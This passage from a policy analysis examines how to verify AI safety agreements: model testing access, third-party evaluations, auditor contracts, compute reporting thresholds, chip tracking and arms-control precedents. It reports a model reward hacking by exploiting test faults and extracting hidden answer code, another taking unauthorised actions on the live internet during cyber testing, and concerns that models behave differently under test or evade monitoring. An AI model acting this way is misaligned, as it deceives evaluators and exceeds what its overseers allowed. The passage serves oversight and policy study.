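A tester who reaches a model over the internet sees only its name and its answers, so the developer could substitute a safer or weaker model than the one it means to release, and the tester might never notice. The tested and released versions can also differ without any intent to deceive. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during 20 business days of testing that the results no longer apply to the released version. Giving testers access earlier allows them more time but makes this problem worse.

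A cryptographic hash of a model's weights could identify the model in a notice, and could also show whether the model that was tested is the one that was released. But testers who can only send questions to the model don't have the weights, so they can't compute the hash. If the developer computes it for them, they have to trust that the developer hashed the model they tested.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A test might work like this:

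1. The developer loads its encrypted model into the protected area, and both sides approve the program that will test it.
2. The chip computes a hash of the model and the program, and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip.
3. The chip runs the tests and releases the results with the signed hash, without showing the weights to the testers.
4. After the release, the chips that serve customers sign a hash of the model they are running, and the testers compare the two.

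Simple versions of this may be fairly close to ready, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign a false hash. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect that states could get around such hardware until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, though these depend on how many people know about a deception and how loyal those people are. Swapping a model before a test might take only a few people.

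A matching hash of the model's weights would also miss changes to the software around the model and to servers the testers don't check. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol with separate classifiers that monitor the model's output as it is generated and can stop an unsafe answer. A company could weaken these classifiers without changing the model's weights, so the hash would have to cover the surrounding software as well. Each chip's attestation also covers only that chip, so a developer with thousands of servers could run the approved model on those the testers check and a different one on the rest.

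A cheaper method is to test again after release. Suppose a model solved 60% of 400 tasks in the official test, and the public version solves 45% of the same tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.45 × 0.55/400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is more than four times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A gap of 3 points would prove nothing. Testers have to compare averages in this way because even the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

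Testers should run the test through an ordinary customer account, so that the company cannot recognise them and give them special treatment. A large gap in results could still come from the public version's safeguards rather than from a different model, and the testers would need the company's help to find out which. Testers also cannot use a customer account to check a model that the company has not released.

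### What a pass shows

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a result can be even with good access. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the tests, in one case to extract hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

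| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but some of the evidence for it came from the company being evaluated.

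Tests also lag behind what models can do, and models may behave differently during tests. The UK institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Callahan argues that these problems undermine government checks like the one GPT-5.6 passed, which rely on models behaving the same way after release. The objection is serious, but METR's examples mostly show the model cheating to get a higher score, while hiding a dangerous ability would require getting a lower one.

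METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that telling whether such a model was safer or more deceptive would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

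### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have reasonable grounds for caution about outside access. A tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can work out parts of its design. A version without safeguards could help a criminal who stole the tester's login, and testers who work with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Testers are also targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

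Testing can also harm people outside both organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident that the UK institute reported on 4 August 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model was running without its cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. At the end of August, Anthropic lifted its pause on outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and announced new rules for testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

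Most of these risks justify controlling how testers work rather than keeping them out. Testers can use the model remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the premises with accounts that expire. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames. Such measures reduce the security risks of outside access, though they take up staff time at the company.

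The time required for testing is harder to avoid. If a company releases a new version about every eight weeks, as OpenAI did in the first half of 2026, 20 working days of testing take up about half the time between releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access or more information can partly make up for a shorter test. Testers could also prepare on earlier versions and use the final days to repeat the most important tests on the version due for release.

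A company's need to keep some information secret doesn't justify giving it control over testers' conclusions. A tester can report that a model is dangerous without revealing how the model works. If some evidence has to stay secret, an outsider who has seen it can judge whether the secrecy is reasonable. In 2025, for example, METR compared the public and full versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found that the redactions were, on balance, justified.

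### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepts free access and credits, and it needs companies to invite it back. It writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that concern about discouraging future invitations affected its judgement calls when drafting the Hugging Face report. It changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI, though it stands by the conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it says it did not change its conclusions or tone.

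METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

METR has published findings a company would not have wanted, which is better evidence of its independence than a conflict-of-interest policy. A friendly evaluator could easily adopt such a policy, but would be much less likely to publish unwelcome findings. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, with access to extra confidential material, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic also deserves some credit for later giving METR wider access.

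Government testers don't need a company's money, but they can come under political pressure. The American testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House also sponsors the Joint Commitment and would like it to look successful, so this arrangement makes a favourable test result from CAISSI a little less convincing.

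### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

The auditors that the six signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised to hire have no date for finishing their work, as Stan notes. A company that intends to ignore its auditor can hire one as easily as a company that intends to listen, so the hiring will say little about either. The contract would say much more, and an outsider should ask each company to publish the answers to these questions:

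- Which models does the audit cover, and does it include those in internal use?
- Will the auditor see the models with and without safeguards, and their complete reasoning?
- When does the work start, and how many working days does it include?
- Can the auditor question staff and choose its own sample of records?
- May the auditor publish its conclusions, and say so publicly if the company refuses access or removes something important?
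- Who can dismiss the auditor, and what other services does it sell to the company?

Confidentiality is a poor excuse for refusing to answer, because OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general terms of its investigation. A company that publishes good terms may still not respect them. It could delay documents or keep the relevant staff busy, just as some European hosts kept inspectors away from what they had come to see. The auditor's right to report obstruction is therefore probably the most valuable term in the contract. That right would be stronger if the auditor were appointed for a fixed period, and if the company had to announce any early dismissal and let the auditor give its own account of the reasons.

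## Reporting computing power

Even an auditor with a good contract sees only the models and records that a company shows it. Outsiders have more ways to check the hardware than the model, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house, power and cool. Most proposals for AI agreements between states, and several laws that apply to companies, therefore rely on compute, the computing power used to train or run models.

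A report on compute can make three different claims:

| Claim | What the report contains | What could contradict it | How hard a false report is to sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips the signatory holds | Numbers by type, ideally with serial numbers, purchases and rentals | Records kept by chip makers, sellers, customs offices and cloud companies | Fairly hard for a company that buys or rents its chips, easier for a state that makes its own |
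| Where the chips are | Addresses, with the number of chips and the power supply at each | Satellite images, electricity records, a visit | Very hard for a site with 100,000 chips, easy for one with 100 |
| What the chips do | A log of jobs, with the purpose and size of each | Repeating some of the jobs, sensors in the data centre, staff | Easy at present, because hardly any outsiders can see inside |

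A state could keep an accurate log of everything its declared data centres do while training a forbidden model in one it never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared uses and searching for undeclared ones as separate tasks, and an agreement needs both.

### Estimating a training run

The usual unit for training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A rough estimate needs only four figures:

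training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is

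10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 on day 29. It would stay well below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws, which the same chips would need 289 days to reach.

A developer can also work out the figure from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens comes to

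6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A regulator should ask a developer for two estimates of its compute, one based on records of the chips and the other on records of the model. A developer that understated its compute would then have to falsify both sets of records so that they agreed.

Outsiders who have neither set must guess, and their estimates can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that one series of Anthropic's Claude models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to train. He halved that figure in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on LessWrong, after Anthropic disclosed more about its models. Part of the revision concerned the precision of the arithmetic. Chips work faster when they keep fewer digits, so the same chips running for the same time can perform very different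 numbers of operations. A threshold should therefore specify how to count operations at each precision.

### The rules in force

Of these rules, only the EU's requires a company to tell a regulator when a model reaches a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies usually plan large runs in advance, they will probably often have to send this notice before training ends.

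The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model that its developer didn't report. The list of designated models is public, but the developer's figures can stay confidential. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

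Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* adds that developers may use either method of estimation if the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin is reasonable given how uncertain the inputs are, but it makes the threshold less precise. A developer that underestimated a run of 1.4 × 10^25 by 30% would get 0.98 × 10^25 and would not have to give notice.

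The Commission's AI Office has begun to request information from developers as well as wait for them to report it. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer that must keep its calculations on file, and may have to hand them over, takes a greater risk by lying than one that only fills in a form.

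In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, as well as the existence and location of computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the proposal took effect.

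Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act explicitly requires a developer to report how much compute a model used or how many chips the company has. The rules don't cover a model that used fewer than 10^26 operations, and neither state has a routine way to check the developer's count.

### How many chips

A false total for computing power is difficult to sustain because few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could require tracking each new chip from the factory to a data centre and comparing the buyer's report with the seller's. The Oxford report *Verification for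 International AI Governance* also favours inspecting chip factories and keeping a register of where chips are.

Older chips are a bigger problem because nobody tracked them this way. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

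A million chips is only 5% of the world total, but a secret project with that many could do about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days if they were all as fast as an H100. Nobody suggests that one owner has them all. The figure is more useful as an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though that limit is still far too high to reassure a rival government.

A company's financial accounts offer another check on the computing power it reports. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and other infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would rent a little over two million H100s around the clock. If the company reported 200,000, the rest of the spending would need an explanation. This test is crude because prices vary and the total includes other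 infrastructure, but companies risk fraud charges if they falsify their accounts.

Reports also have to cover rented chips, because a developer may own very few chips and still control hundreds of thousands under contract. A rule that counted only owned chips would miss most of that developer's computing power. The cloud company's report is the obvious check on the developer's.

Customs records help when chips cross a border legally, but they don't cover smuggled chips or chips that a state makes at home. This is a serious gap for an agreement with China, which makes some of its own AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex. But a state's declared factories could produce more than it reports unless inspectors watch them.

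### Where the chips are

Knowing who bought a chip is much easier than knowing where it is. Epoch traced 78% of the chips to an owner, but the data centres it has located and catalogued hold only 15% of them, although Epoch was looking only for the largest sites.

Large data centres are conspicuous mainly because of their cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten explain how the signs fade as a site gets smaller:

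- **10,000 H100s** draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres.
- **1,000 H100s** need about 1 megawatt, and their coolers resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100 H100s** fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies presumably have better tools than one researcher with public images. But the result fits the account of cooling equipment, so the limit is unlikely to be specific to his program.

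Electricity records reveal sites that draw a lot of power day and night, but these include smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Looking for smaller data centres also means checking many more sites. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A state would also need a rival's electricity companies to cooperate, while it can take satellite pictures without permission.

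These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though this would be difficult at the upper end. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain.

Inspectors can settle the question at a site they already know about. Scher and Thiergart think that states could start immediately with visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors wouldn't have to look at every chip. If a signatory had secretly moved 200 of the 10,000 chips on its list, a visitor who asked to see 150 of them at random would have a

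1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

chance of asking for at least one that was missing. If only one chip in a thousand were missing, the visitor would have to ask for about 3,000. Sampling is therefore good at catching a large diversion and poor at catching a slow leak.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the question and answer take less than 5 milliseconds in total, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. Someone could make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but couldn't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be sped up. As with signed hashes of models, the weak point is the key. Scher and Thiergart expect that most existing chips would need better protection or an added security processor before rival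 states could rely on this method.

One reason to track chips rather than look for secret data centres is that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could do what once took a single large building. A state could therefore get around an agreement that exempts small data centres by dividing a training run among them, just as it could avoid the European rules on military exercises by splitting one exercise into several.

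### What the chips do

A company can report its chips and their locations honestly but lie about what the chips are doing, and how they are used matters most for a promise to slow down. The most developed idea for checking this is compute accounting, in which the operator lists every job, outsiders verify as many as they can, and both sides then assess whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

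Suppose that the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s can account for 95% of the chips' time over a year. The other 5% is about 4.4 million chip-hours, enough for 6.3 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. That is too little for a training run of 10^25 operations, so the operator has shown that it did not carry out a run of that size there. But ten such data centres would together have enough unexplained time for 6.3 × 10^25 operations, so an agreement has to cover the total unexplained time across every site a signatory controls.

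The calculation works only if the listed jobs are real. One test is to repeat part of a job on other computers and see whether the result matches. This could require the developer to reveal its data and code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues also discuss devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. High power use would be suspicious if the log showed only light work, but power readings alone will probably not reveal which model the chips are training.

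Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users mostly requires sending text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, but they would be inefficient for a large training run. This seems promising because inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

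A promise to use certain chips only for running finished models restrains a developer less than it once did, because it would not cover everything that improves a model. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, much of the work consists of generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and that developers now rely much more on later training and on data produced by other models.

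Even with an accurate log, the parties have to agree on how to classify each job. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a classification that companies would find hard to game. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. This is sensible for a limit on research, but it gives companies a reason to complain about every doubtful case.

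Anthropic already publishes such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate for the week of 13–20 July 2026, when AI-driven research took about 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that embedded outside evaluators will monitor such figures. Until they do, outsiders have only the company's word for what it counted as safety. A single week also proves little, since the company could choose a favorable one. A monthly figure with fixed definitions would be much harder to manipulate.

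Anthropic's published accounts can't settle the question either. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. Half of that sum, at the same assumed $2 an hour, would pay for about 30 runs of 10^26 operations. The accounts are therefore consistent with runs of almost any size.

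### How ready the checks are

| Check | Claim it tests | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Number | Usable now | Smuggled and home-made chips, and older ones with unknown owners |
| Satellite images | Location | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | Location | Usable now if the suppliers cooperate | Other industries look similar |
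| Inspectors and cameras | Number and location | Could start soon if the host agrees | Sites nobody has declared or suspected |
| Chips that report their location | Location | Needs more secure hardware | Stolen keys |
| Traffic recorders and power sensors | Use | Needs development and trials | False or disguised jobs |
| Repeating declared jobs | Use | Needs computers both sides trust | Jobs that were not declared |

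Most of the checks that work today test the number and location of chips, while most checks on what chips do are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one device for monitoring chips in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they expected most of the methods they surveyed to need years of work. They also argued that access can often replace technology. A state that lets inspectors stay in its data centres needs fewer monitoring devices than one that keeps them out, although it reveals more secrets.

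Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on controlling chips that inspectors already know about. They give less attention to finding hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is the part most likely to fail. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not the legal and political obstacles, which may well stop an agreement earlier. It also doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

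### Why a fixed threshold drifts

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company's models need. He also said that the figures include training after pretraining.

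Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that its models fall below the 10^26 threshold, but it is more believable than most statements a company makes about itself. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to announce that its models fall below the threshold and then ask for a lower one. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

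The threshold is losing its meaning because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If this continues, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today will fall by a factor of 36 in two years:

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
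|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the same ability | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| H100s needed for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Approximate power | 32 megawatts | 5 megawatts | 1 megawatt |

Training that today needs a cluster large enough for satellites to find would, in two years, need only one that looks like a supermarket from above. Newer chips would shrink the cluster further. A developer that stayed just under 10^26 operations for those two years could legally train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods.

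The sixfold figure is an average that may not hold for every ability or every year. If efficiency only tripled each year, the factor after two years would be 9 instead of 36, and the same run would still need about 3,600 H100s. Cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would offset about 15 months of sixfold progress, or 25 months if efficiency triples. A single cut would soon be out of date at either rate, so a law or agreement needs a schedule for further cuts or somebody with the power to make them.

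Lower thresholds cover more companies and require inspectors to find smaller sites. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of those will probably be unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold can therefore catch ordinary models trained with a lot of compute, and it can also miss powerful ones trained efficiently. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training above a limit, but they set that limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

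backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since a dangerous model might soon need so little that nobody could monitor it. Another commenter thought it meant that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed 10^26, and that matching them would still take about that much even with recent improvements.

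Nesov's reply is convincing for the next year or so, while the most capable models still need large clusters, but it doesn't help much with a long agreement. A limit that stops anyone from reaching a new level of ability this year will not stop a much smaller project from reaching it in 2029, unless the agreement also slows efficiency research. Some proposals recommend publishing such research to keep the parties equal, but that would make the problem worse.

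Regulators could instead set limits on what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of operations misses. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital. A limit on loss alone would have treated them the same and encouraged developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

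Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much AI research they do themselves. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to check from outside than a count of chips, and nobody can test a model until it has been trained. Compute is probably still the best trigger for asking questions, because a regulator can apply it before training starts, but falling below the threshold is a poor reason to exempt a model from further questions.

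### Tanks beyond the Urals

The closest European precedent for declaring equipment is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. Unlike the confidence-building measures, it was legally binding and it limited forces. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains, with similar limits on artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. States had to declare what they held, unit by unit and site by site, and destroy or convert the excess. Inspectors could visit declared sites and count the equipment there.

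In 1989 and 1990, before the counting began, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, including about 16,000 tanks, east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty would cover. It had declared about 41,600 tanks in Europe in January 1989, and it declared about 20,700 when it signed. The move broke no rule, because no treaty was yet in force, and Western governments knew about it. But it let the Soviet Union keep thousands of tanks it would otherwise have had to destroy, and it left other governments wondering whether those tanks might come back.

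The other dispute concerned equipment that stayed where it was. The Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence forces and argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, including these divisions and its marines. This would have exempted 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Soviet Union also tried to exempt about 1,700 armoured vehicles used to guard nuclear missile bases. All 21 other signatories rejected this reading, because the treaty counted equipment on land regardless of which service owned it.

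Inspectors could not have resolved either argument, because everyone knew roughly where the tanks were and the parties disagreed only about which ones counted. The United States had more leverage through ratification, and President George H. W. Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until Moscow gave way. On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to cut its other forces in Europe by as many pieces of equipment as the naval units held. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces from beyond the Urals, including 6,000 tanks, by the end of 1995. This was roughly a quarter of what it had moved there. The first promise was legally binding, but the second was only political. The Senate approved the treaty that November. Russia, which inherited the promise about the Urals, missed the deadline, and in 1996 the other parties accepted an extension.

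Chips are much easier to move than tanks, and negotiations over AI would give a state months of warning before a count. An agreement's first declaration should therefore cover the chips each state held on a date before the talks began, and each state should have to account for every chip that has left its territory since then. The agreement should also count chips by what they can do, regardless of who owns them. If military data centres were exempt, a government could transfer a civilian cluster to its defence ministry without moving any machines, and an inspector who visited every civilian site would find nothing wrong.

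## Establishing that a signatory has cheated, and responding

Suppose a signatory declares 10,000 chips at a data centre and inspectors count 9,400. Somebody may have mistyped a figure. The signatory may have moved 600 chips to a kind of site the agreement doesn't cover, or it may be using them to train a forbidden model somewhere else. Settling in advance what evidence each accusation needs helps observers avoid both punishing honest parties and missing cheats.

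| Kind of non-compliance | What the signatory does | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Breaks a rule without meaning to | It corrects the mistake soon after someone points it out, and its mistakes don't all work in its favour |
| Circumvention | Keeps to the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose | The wording of the rule, and a pattern of conduct that is hard to explain in any other way |
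| Refusal to answer | Withholds an explanation that the rules require | A dated question, the rule, and the reply or the lack of one |
| Deliberate violation | Knowingly breaks the letter of a rule | A rule with one clear meaning, a fact that contradicts the signatory's account, and some sign of intent |

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) uses "violation" only for legally binding agreements. It uses "compliance concerns" when officials haven't yet decided whether a violation occurred, and refers to failures of "adherence" to political promises such as the Vienna Document.

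Several lesser cases from 2022 show how hard it is to judge intent. The Kyrgyz Republic had sent no yearly figures on its forces since 2014, but it was disconnected from the network that states use to send them. Uzbekistan had sent none since February 2003. American officials offered it technical help, but Uzbekistan gave no date for returning to compliance, and after nearly 20 years a technical excuse is hard to believe. Armenia openly withheld its figures, citing its conflict with Azerbaijan. States had also agreed to give notice of at least one exercise each year. Azerbaijan gave no such notice, but its defence ministry had described several exercises on its website, so this looks more like neglect than concealment.

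### False alarms

Suppose 100 companies sign an agreement and 5 of them cheat. A check catches 80% of cheaters and wrongly flags 10% of honest companies. It will flag 4 cheaters and about 10 of the 95 honest companies. Only about 30% of the companies it flags are cheating, even though it is right about most of the 100.

A second check that is equally accurate and relies on different evidence helps a great deal, but the result depends on how the observer combines the two:

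| Rule for accusing a company | Cheats accused | Honest companies accused | Share of the accused who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Both checks flag it | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Either check flags it | 4.8 | 18 | 21% |

These figures assume that the checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. If two checks both rely on the company's own log of what its chips did, one clerical mistake will make both wrong, and the second adds almost no evidence. A chip maker's sales records or an employee's testimony would be more useful. Repeating a check many times also makes a false alarm more likely. If a monthly check wrongly flags an honest company 10% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%.

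How sure an observer needs to be before punishing anyone depends on the cost of each mistake:

required probability of cheating = harm from punishing an honest party ÷ (that harm + harm from letting a cheat go)

If punishing an honest party does three times as much harm as letting a cheat go, the observer should wait until the probability of cheating exceeds 75%. One flag falls far short of that threshold, and a second is just enough to pass it. If letting a cheat go is three times worse, the threshold falls to 25% and one flag is enough. Two governments that agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to act on it, because they weigh these harms differently.

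Governments may also disagree about how many checks to have. Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the inspections would have served as a second check. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

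### A duty to explain

The Vienna Document sets out a procedure for states to follow when they suspect a violation but have not yet made an accusation. It begins with the duty to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can ask for a meeting, which other interested states may attend. It can then call all participating states to a joint session of the OSCE's two main decision-making bodies, which assess the situation and recommend ways to calm it.

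The duty to explain has no size threshold, as the U.S. State Department points out, so a state cannot escape it by splitting an exercise into small parts.

The procedure did not have a good record. In its *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022), Belarus's Foreign Ministry says Belarus used the procedure in 1999 to question other states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and complains that some of them ignored its requests.

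In April 2021 Ukraine invoked the procedure over Russian troops near its border and in Crimea. According to *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023), Russia refused to explain and insisted that it had no duty to. It reportedly also skipped the joint meeting, but it did accept a Swiss inspection from 19 to 21 May. TASS (2021) reported that the inspectors chose an area of about 15,000 square kilometres in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, and that local commanders were to brief them on their units' structure and activity.

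The participating states have kept the Swiss report confidential, so the public doesn't know what the inspectors found. Even a clean report would have proved little. The inspection area was roughly a fifth of the two regions, and Russia had ordered a partial withdrawal about four weeks before the inspectors arrived, so letting them in carried little risk.

### January and February 2022

Russia again sent thousands of troops towards Ukraine in November 2021. On 10 January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect an area starting in Bryansk, near the point where Russia, Belarus and Ukraine meet. Russia accepted the next day, then cancelled on 21 January, citing Covid-19. Belarus turned down a separate Latvian request on 3 February, also citing the virus.

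Five days later Belarus announced Allied Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia that would start in two days. It was not in the yearly calendar. The Baltic states questioned Belarus about it, and Ukraine questioned Russia:

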